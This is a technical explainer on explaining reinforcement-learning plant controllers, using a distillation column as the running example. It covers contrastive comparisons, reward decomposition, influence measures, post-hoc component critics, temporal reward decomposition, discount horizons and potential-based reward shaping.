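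Holding everything as it is makes a good comparison because operators can picture it and it is the same alternative every time. But when the plant needs action, holding may be so poor that almost any move looks good beside it. On the column, B ranks last.

Comparing the chosen move with the one the operator intended answers the question the operator is asking. When Khan and colleagues showed their course recommendations to 37 students, the students repeatedly wanted to ask why one action was better than another, especially if they preferred the other. But somebody has to enter the alternative, and *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (2021), a survey, warns that this can be tedious and sometimes impossible for the user.

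A program can also predict what a person would have done. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues tested this in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) with 628 online participants, who chose the best of seven types of exercise for fictional people. One group had no AI help. Another saw an AI recommendation with only the reasons in its favour. The other three groups saw the recommendation compared with, respectively, the choice laypeople would probably make, a random exercise, and the participant's own earlier choice. Everyone then answered five more questions without help. The table gives the average share of correct answers, adjusted for performance on an earlier test.

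| What participants saw | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|
| Comparison with a likely human choice | 47% |
| Comparison with their own choice | 43% |
| Comparison with a random choice | 41% |
| Reasons for the recommendation only | 39% |
| No AI help | 32% |

The comparison with a likely human choice was the only one significantly better than one-sided reasons, but it was not significantly better than the other two comparisons. Participants who had to enter their own choice first felt less competent and less free in their decisions. These participants were laypeople choosing exercises, which is very different from running a plant. If the results do carry over to control rooms, a display could propose the operator's likely move, perhaps based on records of past shifts, and let the operator change it.

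None of the comparisons protected people from bad advice. In all four groups with AI help, participants followed the AI between 54 and 59 percent of the time when it was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the comparisons failed because the alternative shown in those cases was even worse than the AI's mistake. A display that compared A only with B would have the same weakness. If the critic underestimated the danger of flooding and C was really the best move, the operator would see A beat B by 5 points but would not see C.

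Other methods choose alternatives by rule. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition* compares the selected move with the move that scores highest on each component. On the column, C scores highest on energy and the constraint, while A scores highest on quality and throughput, so the rule compares A with C. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) concerns software that acts on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. When a question names no alternative, it combines the reasons for every valid alternative. For move A, that would give quality and throughput as advantages and energy as a disadvantage. The combined list is complete, but it no longer shows which reason answers which question.

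For a column like this one, it makes sense to show holding and the controller's second choice, and to let operators ask about a move of their own. Holding is a familiar reference point, and the second choice is the alternative the critic rates highest. If the moves are continuous, the second choice should be clearly different, such as a cut in the feed rather than a slightly different valve opening.

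### An alternative that lasts longer than one step

A Q-value is calculated with the policy choosing every later move, so the value of B is for holding for only one step, perhaps five minutes, after which the policy may raise the steam immediately. An operator who asks "why not hold?" is probably thinking about the next hour.

Amitai and colleagues ran into this problem with a simulated car. When the gaps between Q-values were large, the controller tended to return to its original path after one forced move, so the paths with and without that move looked almost identical. They note that in continuous settings, too, a single changed move is likely to be negligible or easy to reverse, and they suggest forcing a sequence of moves instead.

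Kim and colleagues did this for their four water tanks. In one example, a user asks what would happen if the first pump were set to 2.5, and the simulator keeps it there for 200 seconds, or ten control steps. The user can also ask for a more conservative controller, which moves the pump only part of the way, such as 30 percent, from its last setting toward the one the original controller would choose. Or the user can temporarily replace the controller with a simple on-off rule.

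In one test, after the level in the first tank briefly moved in the wrong direction, the user asked for the opposite behaviour. This reduced the wrong-way movement in the first tank but worsened a similar movement in the second, and overall control suffered. An operator who looked only at the first tank would have thought the controller was wrong.

*Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) turns the user's question into a complete alternative policy by adding a preference for the user's suggested moves to the controller's learned Q-values. The new policy favors those moves but may depart from them where another move yields more long-term reward. For the column, an hour of holding could produce much larger differences than one step of B, and the largest difference might be in a different component.

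### Influence when moves are continuous

For continuous moves, MacGlashan and colleagues proposed a measure that needs no comparison move. *Influence* is how far the preferred move would shift if one component were removed. In its ideal form, it compares the best policy for the full reward, π\*, with the best policy for the reward without component *i*:

$$I_i^{*}(s)=\left\lVert \pi^{*}(s)-\pi_{\neg i}^{*}(s)\right\rVert_2$$

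The double bars stand for the distance between the two moves. Engineers would have to train another controller for every component to calculate the distance exactly, so MacGlashan and colleagues make two approximations.

1. They keep the existing component Q-values and leave component *i* out of the sum. They then compare the move that maximizes the full sum with the move that maximizes the reduced sum, written $Q_{\neg i}^{\pi}$. This removes energy, for example, from the present choice only, because the Q-values still assume that the old policy makes all later moves.
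2. They replace the search for each maximum with one small step uphill from the current move $\bar a$. The step has size λ and follows the *gradient*, the direction in which the Q-value rises fastest.

Both steps start from the same move, which therefore cancels when one result is subtracted from the other. Since the two sums differ only by component *i*, what remains is the gradient of that component:

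$$I_i^{\pi}(s)=\lambda\left\lVert\nabla_{\bar a}Q^{\pi}(s,\bar a)-\nabla_{\bar a}Q_{\neg i}^{\pi}(s,\bar a)\right\rVert_2=\lambda\left\lVert w_i\nabla_{\bar a}Q_i^{\pi}(s,\bar a)\right\rVert_2$$

A component has high influence if its Q-value changes quickly as the move changes. Its share is its influence divided by the sum of all components' influences.

Suppose the column's controller can choose any steam flow, and the weighted gradients at the chosen flow are as follows, in points per unit of steam.

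| Component | Gradient | Share of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | −3 | 33% |
| Quality | +4 | 44% |
| Throughput | +0.5 | 6% |
| Constraint | −1.5 | 17% |

The gradients add up to zero because the chosen steam flow maximizes the total Q-value. If they did not, slightly more or slightly less steam would give a higher total. The absolute values of the gradients add up to 9, so energy's share is a third, since its gradient has an absolute value of 3. Throughput has only a small share because its Q-value, which may be very large, hardly changes with the steam flow.

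The shares omit the signs of the gradients. More steam helps quality and throughput but hurts energy and the constraint, and an operator who sees only "energy 33 percent" can't tell whether energy counted for or against more steam. Showing the gradients next to the shares would solve this without extra computation.

At an exact peak, no share can exceed 50 percent, because all the other components together have to balance each component's push. Quality's 44 percent is close to that limit. If the reward had only two components, each would have a 50 percent share, however unequal their weights. The limit doesn't apply if a valve is already fully open, and a real policy network is seldom exactly at the peak.

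A gradient also gives the slope of the curve but not the distance to the next peak. Without the energy component, the column's remaining gradients would add up to +3, so the controller would use more steam. How much more would depend on how quickly the benefits level off. If one controller sets both steam and feed, the shares also depend on the units chosen for each.

Influence is convenient for following a controller over time because it gives one set of shares per moment. MacGlashan and colleagues plotted it for a simulated two-legged walker on difficult terrain. The reward for moving forward had more influence than the penalty for falling during most of the run, except when the walker was in danger of falling into a pit and when it got stuck at an obstacle. At the obstacle, the penalty's dominance indicated that the controller was standing still to avoid falling. A similar plot for a column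 could show when the flooding penalty begins to limit the steam.

These measures answer different questions, and the answers for the column need not agree.

| Measure | Question it answers | Answer for the column |
|---|---|---|
| Component Q-values of one move | What rewards and costs are likely from now on? | Mostly throughput, at +95 |
| RDX | What does this move gain and lose against a named alternative? | Against B: quality +12, throughput +2, energy −6, constraint −3 |
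| MSX | Which few gains are enough to outweigh the losses? | Quality against B, throughput against C |
| Influence | Which components most affect the exact setting? | Quality 44%, energy 33% |

Influence compares the chosen steam flow only with slightly different flows, so it can help explain why the controller did not add a little more steam. To see why the controller raised the steam instead of cutting the feed, an operator needs the RDX.

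### Are the differences really the reasons?

A difference in predicted value is a reason for a move only if the policy uses those values to choose moves. Controllers trained with drQ or HRA do this. The HRA values for the moon lander were poor forecasts, but the engines stayed off because of them.

In an actor-critic method, the policy network chooses the move, and the critic only evaluates it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a tutorial, calls the critic "a learned measuring instrument". How closely the policy follows the critic's estimates depends on the training method. SAC trains the policy directly on those estimates, so the policy follows them closely, though a neural network never does so perfectly.

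An engineer can check whether the policy and the critic agree on a move by adding up the differences in its reward difference explanation (RDX). If the sum is negative, the critic rates the alternative above the move the policy chose. The move's advantages then can't outweigh its disadvantages, so it has no minimal sufficient explanation (MSX). The display should show this disagreement, since it may point to a fault in the policy or the critic.

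The objection is more serious for methods such as PPO, which train the policy largely on observed returns, the rewards that followed its moves. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that the link between component values and decisions is weaker in these methods, and that influence can't be calculated without a critic that evaluates moves. A PPO controller may have learned to raise the steam because high rewards followed in training. If its critic later credited those rewards to throughput instead of quality, the total would stay the same and the policy might not change.

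An operator deciding whether to override a move mainly needs to know its likely consequences, which accurate component values provide even if the policy never used them. An engineer who wants to correct the controller needs to know what shaped its behaviour. The same RDX can usually serve both with SAC, but with PPO the display should label the differences as expected consequences, not as the controller's reasons.

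## Can a controller already in service be explained this way, and can it show when each cost and benefit will arrive?

Most plants that already run a learned controller have no component critics, because the engineers trained it with a single critic for the summed reward. The plant may have kept only the policy network, since choosing moves requires nothing else. Training again with component critics would produce a different controller, which the plant would have to commission from the start. It is more practical to keep the existing policy and work out its component Q-values afterwards. This is possible, but it requires more than the old Q-values.

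### What a finished Q-function leaves out

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, show the problem with a small example. A program moves up or down twice, earning 2 points if it goes the same way both times and 1 if it changes direction. The best total is 2 whichever way it goes first, so a value of 2 for the starting state cannot show which route the program will take. Similarly, nobody can calculate the four components of move A's value from its total of 39 alone.

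Yau and colleagues conclude that the missing information has to be collected during training. Their method keeps a second table, the *belief map*, next to the table of Q-values. For each state and move, it holds the expected discounted number of later visits to every other combination of state and move. The program updates both tables at the same time and by the same rule. If both start at zero, multiplying the expected visits by the reward for each visit always gives back the Q-value exactly:

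$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s',a'}H(s,a;\,s',a')\;r(s',a')$$

Here *H* is the belief map. Replacing *r* with a single component's reward gives that component's Q-value. An engineer could do this even for a quantity nobody had thought of before training, such as cooling water. The drawback is the map's size, since it needs an entry for every pair of state-move combinations. Yau and colleagues say the method works best on small problems, and the exact match is lost when neural networks replace the tables.

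Their conclusion holds for what a program learned to expect in training, but not for what the policy will do from now on, because anyone who can run the policy can record the results. Those results can differ from what the program learned to expect. In one of their tests, a program learned blackjack from a small, fixed set of recorded experience. Its belief map overstated the chance of going over 21 after another card, so the program stopped drawing too early. Simulating the program with a fair deck would not reproduce that overestimate.

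The same could happen on a plant. Suppose a controller holds back steam because its training data contained too many floods. New runs of its policy would correctly show that more steam scores better, so the engineer would know that something is wrong, but not that the cause is an overestimated risk of flooding. All the methods below have this limit, because they forecast how the existing policy will score on each objective, and that forecast may differ from the estimates that shaped the policy.

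### Learning the components from replayed runs

Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska (2024), in *CrystalBox*, developed a way to explain finished controllers for computer networks. One of their examples is video streaming, where a controller picks the picture quality for the next few seconds of video. The result depends on its choice and on the speed of the viewer's connection, which it does not control. Nobody can model connection speeds well, but engineers have recordings of them, called *traces*. A simulator can replay a trace while the controller makes its own moves. The method has four steps:

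1. Run the fixed policy in the simulator against many traces, and record the state, the move and each reward component at every step.
2. In some runs, force a different first move and let the policy make all the later ones. This supplies data on moves that the controller would reject.
3. For each starting state and move, add up the discounted rewards of each component over the following steps.
4. Train a neural network to predict these sums from the state and the move. It has a separate group of output layers for each component.

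A single sum is noisy because the connection may happen to slow down in that trace. Over many samples the predictor learns the average, which is the component Q-value. The policy never changes, and the method also works for continuous moves. To reduce the noise, Patel and colleagues feed the predictor the policy network's internal summary of the state instead of the raw measurements.

In one example, the controller chose medium video quality at one moment and high quality at another, though the two moments had similar recent histories. A standard method that ranks inputs by importance listed the same top inputs for both: recent transmission times, the sizes of the video segments, and the amount of video in the buffer. The component predictions did explain the difference, because they showed an expected stalling penalty for high quality at the first moment but not at the second.

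Patel and colleagues tested the method on a streaming controller and on one that sets how fast a computer sends data over the internet. The streaming reward combines quality, changes in quality, and stalling, while the reward for sending data combines throughput, delay, and loss. They compared the predictor with two methods that run new simulations whenever someone asks for an explanation. One picks past traces at random. The other groups the traces and picks from the group that best matches recent conditions.

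On traces kept out of training, the predictor had the lowest error for all six components, both for the controller's own actions and for alternatives. It produced estimates in under 10 milliseconds, compared with 50 to 250 for the sampling methods. Its accuracy advantage shrank when the test included the many fast connections, where the best choice is nearly always the highest quality and every method predicts well.

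Rare events were harder to predict. Patel and colleagues used the predictor both to tune reward weights and to raise an alarm when a component was about to turn bad. In streaming, when the controller made its usual moves, the predictor caught most long stalls with few false alarms, while the sampling methods missed them all. For alternative moves in the data-sending task, however, the predictor gave many false alarms about high loss. Traces with very poor conditions were scarce in both tasks, as floods and trips are in a plant's records.

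These tests measure how closely the predictions match the simulator. The "true" sums came from simulated runs, so an error in the simulator would affect both the predictions and the test values. That matters little when the simulator replays real connection speeds and the rest of the system is simple software, but much more for a distillation column, whose simulator has to reproduce heat transfer, fouling and slow changes in composition.

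The method also needs a longer horizon to suit a slow process. Patel and colleagues stop adding up rewards after five steps, because a network controller's moves take effect almost at once. On a column with five-minute steps, five steps are only 25 minutes. With a discount factor of 0.99, they carry about 5 percent of the total weight on future rewards. Covering 95 percent takes about 300 steps, or 25 hours. Runs of that length take more time to simulate, and the engineer would need many more of them because the reward sums vary more over a day than over 25 minutes.

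Training the controller and the predictor together did not help when Patel and colleagues tried it on the data-sending task. They added the predictor's error to the controller's training objective. With a small weight on that error, the controller was nearly as good as before but the predictions got worse. With a large weight, the controller got worse and the predictions did not improve. They suspect this happened because the correct component values change whenever the policy does, so the predictor had to keep relearning them. They did not retune the controller's training settings, which might have helped. The result is not evidence against training with component critics from the start, where the policy learns from the component values themselves.

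### What a plant would use instead of traces

A plant also has inputs that its controller does not choose. For an industrial energy system, Lademann and colleagues list the heat demand of the connected equipment, the power demand of other processes in the factory, and energy prices. For a column, these inputs would include the flow and composition of the feed, the steam pressure, and the weather if the condenser is air-cooled. Most plants already store such measurements, but replaying them also requires a simulator that responds to the controller's moves.

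*When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?* (2026), a study of building cooling and heating, shows that this can work on a small scale. In one of its cases, a second copy of the plant simulation replays the week up to a given hour, then tries every possible move under the same load and weather. The replay gives the copy the same internal condition as the original, including temperatures that no sensor measures. The study used these runs to find the cheapest move as a benchmark, but they could also supply component values. Little carries over from one hour to the next in that plant, so comparing the moves on one hour's cost was enough. A heat store or a column would need much longer runs.

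A recorded input is valid for replay only if the controller's moves would not have changed it, as is true of the weather. The feed to a column may not meet this condition, because cutting the feed fills the tank upstream, and the upstream operators will then slow their own unit. A replay of the old feed record would leave out that reaction, so its estimate of move C's effects would be wrong.

Engineers at a plant without a simulator might be able to learn component values directly from its operating records. The learning rule for component critics works on these records if every learning target uses the next move that the fixed policy would choose.

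In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Based on Q-Value Decomposition by Expected State Transitions*, Tsuchiya, Mori and Egi (2023) of Hitachi explain a controller that has already been trained. They train four extra critics on the experience stored from the controller's training and leave the controller unchanged. The controller places emergency power-supply vehicles in three areas before an outage, and each extra critic estimates the value of a placement for one type of accident. The average of the four estimates came within 3.5 percent of the original critic's value.

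That split is by what happens next rather than by objective, which makes it easier to learn. Once the accident type is known, the original critic can estimate the value of everything that follows. It can't do this for energy or quality separately because it estimates only their total, so each component critic has to learn its own future values. In their test, Tsuchiya and colleagues trained their critics alongside the controller, which made training take about five times as long. They leave efficient training of the critics after the controller has been trained to future work.

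Operating records also contain almost nothing about the alternatives to a finished controller's moves, because the controller makes nearly the same move every time it is in the same state. *From Data to Valves* (2026) describes predictors built from the logs of heating and cooling units. On some units, the predictor had learned that valves are open when rooms are hot, because the existing controls had opened them for that reason. It had not learned what opening a valve does to the room. On most units, changing the valve did not change the prediction, and predicted energy use followed past use instead of the valve. The developers had to add physical models for each unit.

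An explanation built on such a predictor would mislead operators when they compare two moves, which is where they rely on it. The plant needs records in which the moves varied for reasons unrelated to the state. These can come from planned step tests or from periods when different shifts ran the unit by hand in different ways. The engineer should also check that the prediction changes in the right direction when only the move changes. For example, the energy component is useless if more steam does not raise predicted energy use.

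### Running the simulator at the moment of the question

An engineer with a good simulator can skip the predictor and run the policy forward whenever someone asks a question. Kim and colleagues do this for their four water tanks in TalkToAgent, a system that answers typed questions about a controller. They chose simulation because it needs no retraining, but acknowledge that a real plant may not have a suitable model.

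The reward at each 20-second step is

$$r_t=-\left[100\,(\hat h_{1,t}-\hat s_{1,t})^2+100\,(\hat h_{2,t}-\hat s_{2,t})^2+\lVert\hat u_t-\hat u_{t-1}\rVert^2\right]$$

where *h* is the level in each of the two lower tanks, *s* its setpoint, and *u* the pair of pump voltages. The hats mean that all quantities are on a normalized scale. A level error of 0.1 on that scale costs 1 point, and so does changing one pump's voltage by 1. The formula has three natural components: tracking in tank 1, tracking in tank 2, and pump effort.

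A language model rewrites the reward code to return each component separately and gives each one a name. If the new code fails to run, another language model reads the error message and suggests a correction. The policy then runs in the simulator from the state in question, and the new function records every component at every step. The resulting *rollout* shows how each component is distributed over time.

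Kim and colleagues asked what the controller's move at 4,000 seconds was meant to achieve. The rollout showed a large tracking penalty for tank 2 right after the move. As described earlier, tank 2 then recovered first, and later both tanks recovered together. The language model wrote that the controller prioritized tank 2 even though this required extra pump effort.

The timing is informative, but it doesn't prove that the controller had this priority. The setpoints change every 800 seconds, including at 4,000 seconds, and a jump in the setpoint causes a large penalty whatever the pumps do. Tank 2 may also have recovered first because of how the pipes connect the tanks. To tell a priority from a physical necessity, an engineer would have to run a second rollout with a move that favours tank 1, then subtract one rollout from the other for each component at each step.

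The system's published accuracy measures how often it sends a question to the right explanation tool. For example, a question about long-term aims should go to the tool for expected outcomes. With the language model GPT-4.1, the system chose the right tool for 96.6 percent of 90 test questions when it had only descriptions of the tools, and for 97.5 percent when it also had a few examples. These figures are not evidence that the language model splits rewards correctly, and no operators took part in the study.

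An engineer can easily test the split for some errors by running the old and new reward functions on thousands of recorded states and checking that the components always add up to the original reward. This would catch a missing term or a wrong sign, but not two swapped component names, so somebody still has to read the code.

A single rollout also shows only one future. Tsuchiya and colleagues object that the most likely future can leave out events that are improbable but very damaging. If more steam raises the chance of flooding from 1 to 3 percent, the most likely run contains no flood for either move, and the constraint component looks the same for both. A proper Q-value estimate averages many rollouts with different feeds and disturbances, and a few dozen would not be enough for an event this rare.

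### When each cost and benefit arrives

Suppose the differences between moves A and B on the column arrive as follows.

| A minus B | First hour | Hours 2 to 3 | Hours 4 to 8 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | −5 | −1 | 0 | −6 |
| Quality | 0 | +4 | +8 | +12 |
| Throughput | 0 | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Constraint | −3 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Sum | −8 | +4 | +9 | +5 |

The steam cost and the higher risk of flooding come in the first hour, while most of the quality gain comes after the third. If the plant switches to another feed in three hours, the last 9 points may never arrive, and A would then be 4 points worse than B. The controller cannot take the switch into account unless the schedule is among its inputs. Even an operator who knows about the switch would find no reason to object in the last column of the table.

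Knowing the timing also makes the explanation easier to check. An operator who checks after half an hour would see higher steam use and no improvement in purity, and might wrongly cancel the move. With the table, the operator would know to look again in the second hour. If purity hasn't started to improve by the end of the third hour, the forecast was wrong.

Rollouts show when each reward arrives without extra work. If no simulator is available, a neural network can learn to predict the timing. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) introduces *Temporal Reward Decomposition*, which replaces the critic's single output with the expected reward at each of the next *N* steps and one number for all later rewards. These numbers add up to the ordinary Q-value.

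Their illustration is a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down. The lists are much easier to tell apart:

| Route | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

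Both routes earn 4 points before discounting. The drone goes down only because the coins come sooner.

The network learns the first entry in its list from the reward just received. The target for each later entry is the discounted entry one place earlier in the next state's list, because a reward three steps from now will be two steps away after the next move. When Towers and colleagues trained only the sum of the list, the separate entries did not converge to the right values. Many different lists have the same sum, which is the ambiguity Yau and colleagues described.

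The method has been applied to finished controllers for three Atari video games. A new network first learned from the old controller's stored experience and then from further play. It scored about as well as the original, and training ran about 10 percent slower. In *Space Invaders*, the lists showed a reward every eight or nine steps. The next two rewards appeared as sharp peaks, and later ones were spread over several steps because their timing was uncertain.

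The retrained network is a new controller. It scored close to the old one in the games, but it may make different moves, so on a plant its list may not explain the controller in service. An engineer could avoid this by keeping the old policy and training only the list, using the old policy's next move in every training target.

Comparing the lists for two moves can show whether an alternative loses a reward or merely delays it. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, Towers and colleagues compared firing now with waiting. Firing had a higher expected reward at first, then a lower one by a similar amount, and after that the two were equal. If the controller doesn't fire now, it will probably fire a step or two later and collect the same reward. Holding the column for one five-minute step could give the same pattern, with the quality gain arriving slightly later. An operator who sees this knows there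 is time to check the analyser before accepting the move.

Towers and colleagues leave the combination with reward components to future work. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) makes that combination. It predicts the expected value of each reward component at each future step, so that the Q-value becomes a double sum:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{h=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{h}\,w_i\,R^{\pi}_{i,h}(s,a)$$

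$R^{\pi}_{i,h}$ is the expected reward from component *i*, *h* steps after the first reward. The same method can predict events instead of rewards. For the column, it could give the chance of a flooding alarm at each future step, which operators may find more useful than a number of penalty points.

Eight hours of five-minute steps are 96 steps, so four components would need 384 outputs. Towers and colleagues reduce the number by grouping neighbouring steps. If the column had one output per hour for each component, plus one for everything later, it would need 36. Hourly figures are also about as precise as an operator could use.

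### How far ahead the controller looks

*Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that a controller with discount factor γ takes rewards into account over about 1/(1 − γ) steps. The tank controller of Kim and colleagues has a discount factor of 0.9, which gives about 10 steps, or 200 seconds at 20 seconds per step. A reward at the next setpoint change, 800 seconds away, counts at 1.5 percent of its full value.

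This figure is called the *effective horizon*, and rewards beyond it still count. If the reward were the same at every step, the tank controller would give about 35 percent of the total weight to rewards after 200 seconds. The table compares the tank controller's horizon with three others. The heat pump's settings come from *Counter-Dyna* (2026) and the greenhouse's from *Improving greenhouse fruit-production control by integrating reinforcement learning* (2026).

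| Controller | Discount factor | Horizon in steps | Horizon in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four water tanks | 0.9 | 10 | 200 seconds |
| Heat pump | 0.95 | 20 | 20 hours |
| Column in the example | 0.99 | 100 | 8 hours |
| Greenhouse | 0.995 | 200 | 16 hours |

To make a controller look a given time ahead, an engineer divides that time by the step length and chooses the discount factor γ so that 1/(1 − γ) equals the result. A controller with 20-second steps that should look four hours ahead needs a γ of about 0.9986. Small changes in γ near 1 greatly affect how much later rewards count. *Comparative Evaluation of MILP, MPC, and Reinforcement Learning for Commercial Battery Dispatch* (2026) uses 0.999, which leaves a reward 96 steps ahead at 91 percent of its value, whereas 0.99 would leave it at 38 percent. A long horizon with short steps makes training harder, because many more moves could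 have caused each later reward.

The discount affects the explanation as well as the choice. On the column, a reward six hours ahead counts for about 49 percent of its full value, so the 8 points of quality in hours 4 to 8 represent roughly 16 points of actual improvement. Towers and colleagues remove the discount in their plots to show the rewards the controller expects to receive. A plant display could offer the discounted figures to explain the choice, along with the undiscounted ones, which are better for planning and for comparison with the meters.

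Comparing the versions with and without the discount can also help diagnose a short-sighted controller. On the heating network, Lademann and colleagues suspected that the discount factor was one of three reasons the controller failed to use cheap electricity. An engineer could simulate a day in which the controller charges the store when power is cheap, and compare it with the controller's usual behaviour. If charging scores better only without the discount, the discount factor is the cause. If it scores worse either way, raising the discount factor alone will not make charging worthwhile, and the engineer should check the weights next.

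## Does the split survive a heavily shaped reward?

The distillation column's reward is convenient because an operator would recognize each of its four components as an aim of the plant. Published rewards also contain terms that engineers added to make learning easier. A component critic learns a value for each of those too, so these terms appear in the reward difference explanation (RDX) alongside energy and quality.

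### What plant rewards contain

*HOFLON* (2025) describes a controller for starting up a polymerisation reactor and switching it between product grades. Its reward at step *k* is

$$r_k=(e_{k-1}-e_k)-\alpha\,e_k+\alpha\exp(-e_k/\sigma^2)-\lambda_1(u_{1,k}-u_{1,k-1})^2-\lambda_2(u_{2,k}-u_{2,k-1})^2$$

The error *e* is the sum of the squared deviations of polymer concentration and temperature from their setpoints, with each variable scaled so that its setpoint is 1. The first term is the decrease in *e* since the previous step, and the last two terms penalize sudden changes in the reactor's two inputs, *u*₁ and *u*₂. The constant σ is 0.05, and α, λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. The reward has no term for energy, output or profit.

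The squared error and the exponential bonus both measure closeness to the setpoints, but on very different scales. If one variable is 5 percent off, the squared error subtracts 0.0025α from the reward, while the bonus drops by 0.63, from 1 to 0.37. If each term had its own bar and α were 1, the bonus would look about 250 times as important as the tracking error, although an operator would see them as the same aim.

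Rewards for buildings usually do include energy. Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, trained controllers in simulation to choose heating and cooling setpoints for eight zones:

$$r_t=-\omega\,\lambda_E\,P_t-(1-\omega)\,\lambda_T\sum_{i=1}^{8}c(T_{i,t})$$

*P* is the power used, and *c* is how many degrees a zone is outside the range of 20 to 26 °C. The weight ω sets the balance between energy and comfort. The scaling constants λ bring watts and degrees to a similar size, but they mean nothing to an operator. A display can undo them by dividing the energy bar by ωλ_E, which gives a discounted sum of watts over ten-minute steps. Dividing that sum by six converts it to watt-hours.

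*PIRS* (Zaregarizi and Yavari, 2026) controls batteries and air conditioning in five simulated houses, using a reward that is a weighted sum of three terms: 0.6 for energy, 0.2 for comfort and 0.2 for the grid. The grid term is again electricity use, but multiplied by its price or carbon intensity. The comfort term is 1 − |PMV|/3, where PMV (predicted mean vote) is a standard index of how warm or cold people feel, from −3 to +3.

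Some numbers in a reward reflect units or the training schedule. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets a weight of one million in a reward for keeping a reactor's concentration at its reference value, probably because concentration errors are small numbers. It also applies a factor that grows during the run:

$$\frac{\exp(5t/T)-1}{\exp(5)-1}$$

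Here *t* is the time since the start and *T* is the length of the run. Halfway through, the factor is only 0.076. This weighting steers learning toward the steady state at the end, but it also makes the bar for a given error depend on when the error occurs. A reactor in continuous service has no end of run, so the engineer would have to fix the factor at some value before showing the bars.

Penalties on abrupt moves are harder to classify. The controller in *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) chooses which chillers run on an Australian campus, and its reward discourages frequent switching. If frequent starts wear out the compressors, an operator would call reducing them an objective. If engineers added a similar penalty only because early versions of a controller behaved erratically, it is a learning aid. The formula can be the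 same in both cases, so someone has to ask the engineers why they added the penalty.

| Term | Example | What it is to an operator |
|---|---|---|
| Energy use | Power for heating and cooling | An objective |
| Setpoint tracking | Squared error in the reactor | An objective, if the setpoint matters to the product |
| Comfort or quality proxy | Comfort index in the houses | An objective in name, though the measurement may not match it |
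| Penalty on abrupt moves | Chiller switching, reactor inputs | An objective if it stands for wear |
| Proximity bonus | Exponential term in the reactor | Part of setpoint tracking |
| Reward for progress | Fall in the reactor's error | A learning aid |
| Scaling constants and time factors | The million, the growing factor | No meaning in themselves |

Many rewards also penalize limit violations, or multiply and clip terms, which can break the additivity that the split relies on. Even when all the terms add up to the total, learning aids can fill the display with bars that no operator asked for. One kind of learning aid provably avoids this problem.

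### Shaping that cancels

A *shaping reward* is a term that engineers add to make learning easier, not because they value the quantity it measures. For example, a purity reward that arrives only after several hours gives an untrained agent little guidance, so an engineer might add a reward for each step toward the purity target.

Reward shaping can go wrong. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describe a simulated bicycle that two researchers trained in 1998. They rewarded it for riding toward a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned reward on the part of each circle that led toward the goal.

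The slides explain the solution of Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The engineer chooses a *potential* Φ, a function that gives every state a score. For the column, it could be minus the distance from the purity target. The shaping reward for going from state *s* to state *s′* is the discounted change in this score:

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

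*Potential-based shaping* adds points for moving toward the target and subtracts them for moving away. Ng and colleagues proved that it leaves the best policy unchanged, and that no other added reward is guaranteed to do so unless the engineer knows more about how the plant behaves.

To see what this does to an explanation, give the shaping reward its own component Q-value. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The next step, discounted once, contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), which cancels the first step's γΦ(s₁). After *T* steps, only the two ends remain:

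$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\gamma^k\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{k+1})-\Phi(s_k)\right]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the term with γ^T disappears, the component Q-value is

$$Q_F^{\pi}(s,a)=-\Phi(s)$$

The move *a* does not appear on the right-hand side. Raising the steam, holding and cutting the feed all start from the same state, so they have the same shaping value, which cancels in the RDX. The shaping component's gradient with respect to the move is also zero, so it has no influence, and the minimal sufficient explanation (MSX) cannot include it.

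Klassen points out that this identity holds for any policy, not only the best one. The cancellation happens along every possible run, so poor moves and random disturbances don't affect it. This matters because an explanation has to describe the controller the plant actually has.

The term with γ^T disappears under conditions that an engineer can check:

- If the run never ends, the discount factor must be below 1 and the potential must be bounded, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains. Then γ^T shrinks to zero while Φ stays within fixed limits.
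- If the run can end, the potential must be zero in every final state. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) shows that the leftover term can otherwise change the best policy, because it depends on where the run ends.

A plant runs for months, but training runs may end in a trip. Suppose the column trips ten steps from now with a potential of −30, and the engineer forgot to set the final potential to zero. The shaping component then keeps a leftover of −27 points. A move that makes the trip more likely scores worse on the shaping component, although the real danger is the trip. If the potential is positive, the leftover is a bonus that rewards the controller for ending the run early.

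If the potential is −30 just before a trip and zero at the end, the last shaping reward is 0 − (−30), or +30. This cancels the −30 added by the previous step, although in the reward log it looks like a reward for tripping. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the final potential is set to zero because each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, and no step follows the last one to subtract what it added.

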